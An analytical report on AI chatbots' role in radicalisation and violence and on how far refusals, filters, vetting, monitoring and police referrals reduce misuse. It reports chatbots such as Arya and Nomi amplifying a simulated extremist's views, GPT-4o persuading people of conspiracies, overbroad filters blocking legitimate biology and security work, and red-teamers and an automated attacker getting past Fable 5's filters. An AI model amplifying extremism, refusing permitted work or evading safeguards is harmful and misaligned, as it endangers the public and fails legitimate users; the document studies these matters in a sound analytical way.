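| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

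Arya belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right. It encouraged the user or made his claims more extreme in three-quarters of its answers, often adding conspiracy theories he hadn't asked about. Among the other nine systems, about one answer in 30 scored 4 or 5, and more than half of the answers clearly challenged the user. Nomi and Replika most often simply agreed with him.

Scores depended far more on the system than on the subject or the phase. The nine mainstream systems averaged 1.8 with the curious user, 1.6 with the committed extremist and 1.7 with the one who wanted to act, so they did not become more careful as the danger grew. Their scores rose during conversations, from 1.6 at the first answer to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi changed most, in some conversations rejecting extremist claims at the start and adopting them by the end. Claude's score did not rise. Claude also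 recognised that the user was moving towards extremism and suggested that he talk to people he trusted.

Dukić and colleagues conclude that companions are riskier than general chatbots, with an average of 2.0 against 1.5. The evidence for companions as a class is thin, as they partly acknowledge. They tested only three companions, and Nomi produced 22 of their 33 high-risk answers, while Character.ai did better than Gemini. The analysts had also set the companions up as "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal" friends. A general chatbot with the same instructions might have become more agreeable too.

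The rise during conversations has a similar weakness, since some of it may reflect tougher questions. After the two standard prompts, the analysts could write their own, and they pressed harder where a system gave a worrying answer. However, real users can also press, and for much longer than ten messages.

A more basic limit is that the tests measured the chatbots' answers, not changes in people. Both analysts were pretending to be extremists, so nobody knows whether a real user would have believed Nomi, found it ridiculous or closed the app. Dukić and colleagues note that little data links such conversations to what people go on to do.

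### Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Other researchers have measured whether a chatbot can change people's minds, and the best-known result is encouraging. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. Some then talked briefly with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory, while others discussed an unrelated subject with it.

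The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, so someone who rated his confidence at 80 out of 100 beforehand would typically drop to about 64. The effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of those who had debated their theory no longer leaned towards believing it.

In a later experiment, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in AI. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the instructions to the model and found that it failed to persuade people when it couldn't use factual evidence. Conspiracy believers changed their minds in response to information, without being offered a new group, which counts against the view that they only want to belong.

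Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the ordinary version had very similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot more highly when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting false theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

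These experiments supply part of what the ISD tests lack. If a few exchanges can move belief in either direction, months of conversation could plausibly make someone more extreme with a program like Arya, or less extreme with one that argues back. But people choose their chatbots, and a committed antisemite may prefer Arya and never talk to one that disagrees with him. Also, very few people with radical beliefs ever turn to violence.

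### Few cases and many users

The number of known cases puts a rough limit on how often chatbots make people violent. If a billion people used chatbots and one in a million became an attacker each year as a result, there would be 1,000 extra attackers a year. Researchers know of only a handful of attackers who used chatbots at all. Investigators will have missed some, since they don't always examine a suspect's chat history, but probably not hundreds every year. The effect on an average user must therefore be tiny, though it could still matter because one attacker can kill many people.

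Chatbots may not have caused most of the known cases. If 70 percent of young people use chatbots (an invented figure), about 70 percent of young attackers would have used one even if chatbots influenced nobody. Lonely people may also be more likely both to seek out an AI companion and to become dangerous. A better test would compare attackers' chat logs with those of people who had similar grievances but never attacked anyone, as Brown and colleagues did with posts on extremist forums. AI companies hold the data for such a study, but none has published one.

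A chatbot also can't provide the standing among peers that members of 764 seek. Praise from a program that praises nearly everyone means little, and Chail seems to have sensed this when he asked Sarai whether its love was only programming. ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar that she would be worshipped, but the worship would have had to come from other people. Prosecutors say that the woman in Washington State had agreed to livestream the attack, which suggests that Van Rootselaar still wanted a human audience.

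## How much protection refusal training can give

A refusal can withhold information, which limits what a person is able to do. It can add effort or delay, which tests how long he will persist. It can also withhold approval of a plan, which may affect whether he is willing to act at all. Chail already owned a crossbow when he opened Replika, so there was little information left to withhold from him, but a program that declined to call his plan wise would have withheld approval.

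A model can decline to explain how to make a weapon and still agree that the user's enemies deserve to suffer. A test that counted only whether the model gave instructions would score that conversation as safe.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when other websites have the same details. This makes more sense as a way to avoid encouraging a user's fascination with earlier killers, the way an extremist forum might encourage it, than as a way to withhold information, since it would do little to keep the details from people who lack them. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so historians and journalists will also get less detail.

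OpenAI is also working on letting ChatGPT end conversations in which the user seems fixated on hurting people. This would remove a companion that might encourage the user but might also talk them out of violence, as Sarai partly did with Chail. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1 percent of the people who want help with some harmful act would succeed without AI, and that AI multiplies their chance by 1.42, the central estimate from the Active Site laboratory trial. If the model helps everyone, 1.42 percent succeed. If refusals stop 70 percent of these people from getting its help, that group is back to a 1 percent chance:

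30% × 1.42% + 70% × 1% = 1.13%

If AI instead multiplies the chance by 4.16, the figure from Zhang and colleagues' written biology tests, the same refusals reduce success from 4.16 to 1.95 percent. (The 1 and 70 percent are invented. The 4.16 is strictly an odds ratio, but at such a low starting rate this hardly matters, since the exact figure would be 4.03 percent instead of 4.16.)

Among 100,000 people seeking help, refusals would prevent about 290 successes in the first case and 2,200 in the second. Refusals are equally reliable in both cases, but they would prevent more than seven times as many successes in the second because there is more help to withhold.

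Substitutes reduce that value. If half of the people the model refuses find equally good help elsewhere, refusals prevent half as many successes. Even a weaker substitute matters. If everyone the leading model refuses turns to an older model that triples their chance of success, the success rate falls only from 4.16 to 3.35 percent. The value of refusals is therefore the difference between how much the refusing model would help and how much the best available substitute would.

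The example also treats everyone as equally capable, which probably makes refusals look more effective than they are. Suppose the 30 percent who get past them are more skilled and have a 2 percent chance of succeeding unaided, while the rest have about a 0.57 percent chance. The average unaided chance is still 1 percent, but with the larger multiplier, 2.9 percent of people succeed despite the refusals, instead of 1.95 percent.

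Anthropic has published some evidence on how much its 2026 models help. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra filters covering hacking, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a chemical weapons planning trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but three people are too few for a reliable comparison. In another exercise, on protecting crops from disease, two of three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. This suggests that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but the exercise can't measure how much the model helped because every team had it.

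### Whether obstacles stop crime or move it

Situational crime prevention tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks and lighting, without trying to change the offenders. The usual objection is that offenders will go somewhere else, pick another target or use another method, which criminologists call displacement. The same objection applies to refusals, since a user can try another chatbot.

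Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 574 observations from 102 evaluations of such measures. They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected places or targets, in 27 percent. In the 13 evaluations where they could compare the sizes of the effects, the increase in crime displaced to other places tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

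Those percentages are only a general guide, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of the offenders went elsewhere. Evaluators can also miss displacement if offenders move to a place or type of crime that nobody measured. Still, EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from a European crime prevention network, gives a good reason to expect many offenders to give up. Much crime depends on a convenient place, such as an industrial area that empties in the evening, and an equally convenient one may not be available.

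A West German traffic law shows that even a small obstacle can deter theft. In 1980 the country introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief without one was likely to attract attention. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts fell. Anyone who planned ahead could have brought a helmet, so most of the prevented thefts would probably have been impulsive.

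The comparison with chatbots is encouraging but imperfect, because a burglar who gives up on one street has to find another, whereas switching to a rival chatbot takes seconds. Most of the research is also about ordinary crimes such as theft, and someone who has planned a massacre for months is unlikely to give up as easily as a boy who wanted a ride home. The research gives good reason to think that refusals stop many casual offenders, but little reason to think they stop determined ones. A refusal could also deter someone from trying other models if he assumes that they will refuse too or that somebody is watching, but Guerette and Bowers' findings can't show whether this happens.

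### Other models, teachers and tools

How easily a refused user can find a model that will answer varies by subject. For biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 15 plainly harmful requests, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times. Three others, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused only once. All three are open-weight, so their developers can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. The test measured only whether a model answered, and an answer from a weak model may be wrong or useless.

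An open-weight model that refuses gives less protection than it seems to. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also refused all 75 times, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can alter a downloaded copy. The developer can't close the user's account or repair the model afterwards. Altering a copy still takes effort, and the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied found open-weight models slow and demanding to run.

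A dispute in June 2026 centered on what substitute models can do. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

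If so, the filters' failure gave nobody a new ability, and the filters would have prevented nothing even if they had worked. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound. It has also proposed grading such failures partly by how much more they let a user do than existing tools allow, which is the same comparison as the gap in the worked example.

People can also substitute for an AI model that refuses. Members of the Com teach one another, and a teenager who wants to knock an opponent offline can buy the attack. Large organisations can use their own staff. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but his other requests concerned a large, sustained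 operation whose staff could presumably write a plan themselves.

### What refusals cost everyone else

Trained refusals now seem to hinder most legitimate users very little. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, and none refused more than 0.44 percent of them overall. The highest rate in any one language was 2 percent, in Zulu. A nurse's questions may sound more alarming than a test's, such as how much of a drug would be fatal. But Anthropic tested Fable 5 on legitimate requests that touched on sensitive subjects, and the model refused 0.01 percent of them when developers used it directly and 0.49 percent in the consumer app, where it has additional instructions.

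Biologists have had more trouble. In the main part of their study, Weidener and colleagues gave the models 47 protein design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in how dangerous the target was. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent for Kimi K2.6, which must therefore have refused more than four-fifths of the harmless versions.

Grok 4.20 was the best model at distinguishing the harmless versions from the most dangerous ones, yet it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Frequent refusal is therefore a poor sign of good judgement. But the scoring counts refusing the most dangerous versions as a success, although these were written as legitimate research, and a scientist working on a vaccine might disagree with that scoring. Weidener and colleagues work for a company that uses AI for science, so they have an interest in models that refuse less.

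Many of these refusals came from filters outside the model rather than from refusal training. Each time a Claude model turned down one of the 15 harmful requests, a filter had blocked the answer, so the test can't show what the model itself would have done. Filters also cause most of the inconvenience that Anthropic reports. At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's filters would interrupt fewer than 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

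The burden fell mainly on people in certain jobs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it narrowed the filter, which reduced the number of blocks by about 85 percent and suggests that most of the blocked questions had been safe to answer. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results are now blocked far less often, but virologists and drug developers still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

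Security staff had a similar experience. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which covers the version released in September, reports about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session for programmers. The new version can look for vulnerabilities, but the filters still redirect requests to develop attacks that exploit them, which defenders sometimes need to test their own systems.

Redirected users in Anthropic's apps still get an answer from an older, less capable model. Redirection burdens legitimate users less than a refusal would, and it withholds little more than the newer model's extra ability. That makes sense if people could get the older model's help anyway.

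### Rare disasters, impatient people and AI agents

Even a small effect can justify refusing if the harm is large enough. Suppose that 100 people a year try to build a weapon that would kill 10,000 people, that each has a 0.01 percent chance of success, and that help from AI doubles that chance. Refusals that stop 70 percent of them from getting that help would prevent about one attack every 143 years, or an average of 70 deaths a year.

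Now suppose that 1,000 people a year plan knife attacks, and that AI increases the number who succeed from 500 to 505, each killing one person. The same refusals would prevent 3.5 deaths a year.

All of these inputs are invented, and those for the weapon are the hardest to estimate. If the chance of success without AI were ten times smaller, refusals would save 7 lives a year instead of 70. But few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot how to kill thousands, so refusing does very little harm as long as the refusal is narrow.

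Refusals are also valuable because they slow people down. By Righetti's estimates, most people who put a month into a plot would give up within three, so a refusal that sends someone back to textbooks for several weeks could end some plots even if the textbooks contain the answer. However, someone who gives up easily might have failed at a long project anyway, so the delay should prevent the most harm where AI would otherwise have made the task quick.

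AI agents make some tasks quick, so their refusals can withhold more than information. Someone who can't get an explanation from a chatbot can often find one in a book or a video, but neither will do the work for him. A beginner who depends on an agent for every step loses its skill as well as its information when it refuses. The Ethiopian hacker could hardly have broken into 14 companies if his agents had reliably refused.

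Long tasks give a safeguard more chances to notice what is going on. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5's filters intervened in 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. By then, an agent may already have done something useful for an attacker. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5, tested without the filters, declined requests whose danger was clear only from what the user had asked earlier. Some older safeguards judged each message separately and would have missed the danger.

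### Filters, identity checks and monitoring

A company that wants to prevent misuse can combine refusal training with several other measures, some of which don't depend on the model at all:

| Safeguard | What it mainly affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Ability, persistence and perhaps willingness | Persistent users, other models |
| Filters | Ability and persistence | Many legitimate users blocked |
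| Identity-based access | Ability | Misuse by trusted people |
| Account monitoring | Chance of getting caught | Loss of privacy, new accounts |
| Reports to police | Chance to act | False alarms |
| Controls on materials | Ability | No use against simple attacks |
| Work with communities | Interest and willingness | Little evidence from AI companies |

Anthropic's tests suggest that training is enough to stop most people who simply ask for harmful help. The company gave its models harmful requests covering 16 subjects in seven languages. Mythos 5, without filters, responded safely 97.1 percent of the time, and Fable 5, with filters, 96.9 percent. The difference is too small to be meaningful, so the filters for hacking and biology evidently added little across so wide a range of subjects.

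Filters matter more against people who keep trying. Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a simple hacking task. It succeeded on most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which has no filters that block hacking. It succeeded on 73 percent with Opus 4.7 and 57 percent with Opus 4.8, which have some, and on 5 percent with Fable 5. Filters probably explain most of this drop, but the models also differ in their training.

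Outside testers found weaknesses in Fable 5's filters. Within a few hours, specialists at AISI got answers that the filters should have blocked. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got a model with very similar filters to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its technique to the final version, which is enough expert work to deter nearly every teenager but very few organised gangs.

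Identity-based access tries to keep a model useful for people whom filters inconvenience. Anthropic's verification programmes give vetted security staff and life scientists versions with fewer restrictions. This serves a virologist better than inferring who she is from her questions. But it depends on checking identities properly, which companies were not ready to do for everyone. In June Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for all users, including Americans, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

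Vetting also selects people with training and access to laboratories, who could do the most damage if they wanted to. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was someone who would probably have passed such a check. Programmes like these therefore need a way to notice misuse by approved users.

Monitoring can help detect attacks spread over many requests. Partly for this reason, Anthropic decided to keep all conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Some business customers wanted more privacy, and the company has since developed a system that stores the records on the customer's own computers and normally leaves any human review to the customer. This is reasonable for a bank worried about its secrets, but it would work less well if the person reviewing the records were also the one misusing the model.

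Monitoring can lead a company to close an account, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who get around its safeguards may lose access. Closing an account removes one source of help but doesn't stop someone from opening another, as Van Rootselaar did. A company also can't monitor copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, so strict monitoring may push the most careful offenders towards these models.

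### Telling the police

A person whose request is refused can still try something else, but reporting him to the police may lead to someone visiting him. Reporting can therefore work against attacks that take no technical knowledge. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

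It is hard to judge from that number how well reporting works, because OpenAI gave no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline. If one referral in 100 concerned somebody who would have attacked (an invented figure), 200 referrals might prevent two attacks and send the police after 198 people who would have hurt nobody. Many might think that worthwhile, but some of the 198 could be people in distress who would then stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027, which could help if they include what the police found.

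Other companies' rules are less clear. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a conversation to the police, one involving an alleged threat against its chief executive. Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports. This gives the company room for judgement, but users can't easily know what will remain private, and outsiders can't easily tell whether similar threats get similar treatment.

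*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, proposes a law requiring companies to report clear threats and an independent group of experts to decide difficult cases. It concedes that the law alone might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, in which the danger was not clearly imminent. The expert group seems the more useful part of the proposal. OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the account in that case, and outside experts would have less reason to worry about the company's reputation. But they would have to work quickly and would need to see private conversations.

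### Materials and communities

Controls on materials have a large advantage over refusals because they work no matter who gave the advice. A supplier that refuses to sell a dangerous ingredient stops the customer whether he learned about it from Claude, an altered open-weight model or a friend. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders.

These controls may be getting weaker. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, observes that DNA has become cheaper to make and that standard kits and equipment are easy to get, so obtaining materials is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic also tests whether its models could help someone get past DNA screening, because such help would weaken two safeguards at once.

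Work with communities addresses people's interest in causing harm and their willingness to do it. A company can affect these only slightly by withholding information. Such work could mean helping families respond when someone talks about violence, or giving young hackers a legal way to win recognition. AI companies have done little of this. In November, OpenAI announced tools for interrupting harmful behaviour and directing people towards help (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Chatbots could similarly suggest help to people drifting towards violence, as Claude did in the ISD tests, but nobody has measured whether such suggestions change what people do.

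### Knives, hacking and weapons of mass destruction

Refusing technical information probably prevents very few deaths from stabbings, shootings with easily available guns and other attacks that take little skill. Refusing to praise the idea of an attack, write stories about it or help plan it over several months could matter more, because this affects how willing someone is to attack and whether they persist. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to give under-18s less practical information about weapons even if their conversations show no sign of violence. That might slow an impulsive teenager somewhat, but reporting serious threats and involving the people around the teenager look more promising.

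Refusals give more mixed protection against ordinary cybercrime. Refusing to explain a technique achieves little when a beginner can commit the crime with a bought service or a free script. Refusals matter more for breaking into a company, because agents now supply skill that a beginner doesn't have and can't easily buy. If the best models refuse reliably, they should prevent a good many of these intrusions, and filters make refusals more reliable. But substitutes improve quickly, and once an open-weight model can do the same work, refusals stop only people who can't be bothered to set it up. Refusals may therefore mainly give companies time to fix their vulnerabilities before every beginner has an equally good agent.

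It also matters which hacking requests a model refuses. Defenders need to find weaknesses in their own software, and the attackers they fear may already have another tool. Blocking the search for vulnerabilities would therefore seriously hinder defenders and might do little to stop attackers, so Anthropic's decision to allow it in Fable 5.1 while still restricting attacks looks sensible.

The case for refusing is strongest for mass-casualty weapons because a single successful attack could kill more people than years of stabbings. This holds despite the doubts about how much AI helps. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it isn't certain that the model can. Anthropic judges the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low but not negligible with its safeguards in place.

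If the main obstacle is practical skill, refusals will prevent fewer attacks than Anthropic's caution suggests. But nobody can safely test this by removing the refusals, and a narrow refusal does the public little harm. The broad biology filter is harder to justify, since it delays medical research that could save many lives. It made more sense as a temporary measure while Anthropic developed a narrower filter.

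Refusals and filters are also designed for people who use the model through the company's service. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model.
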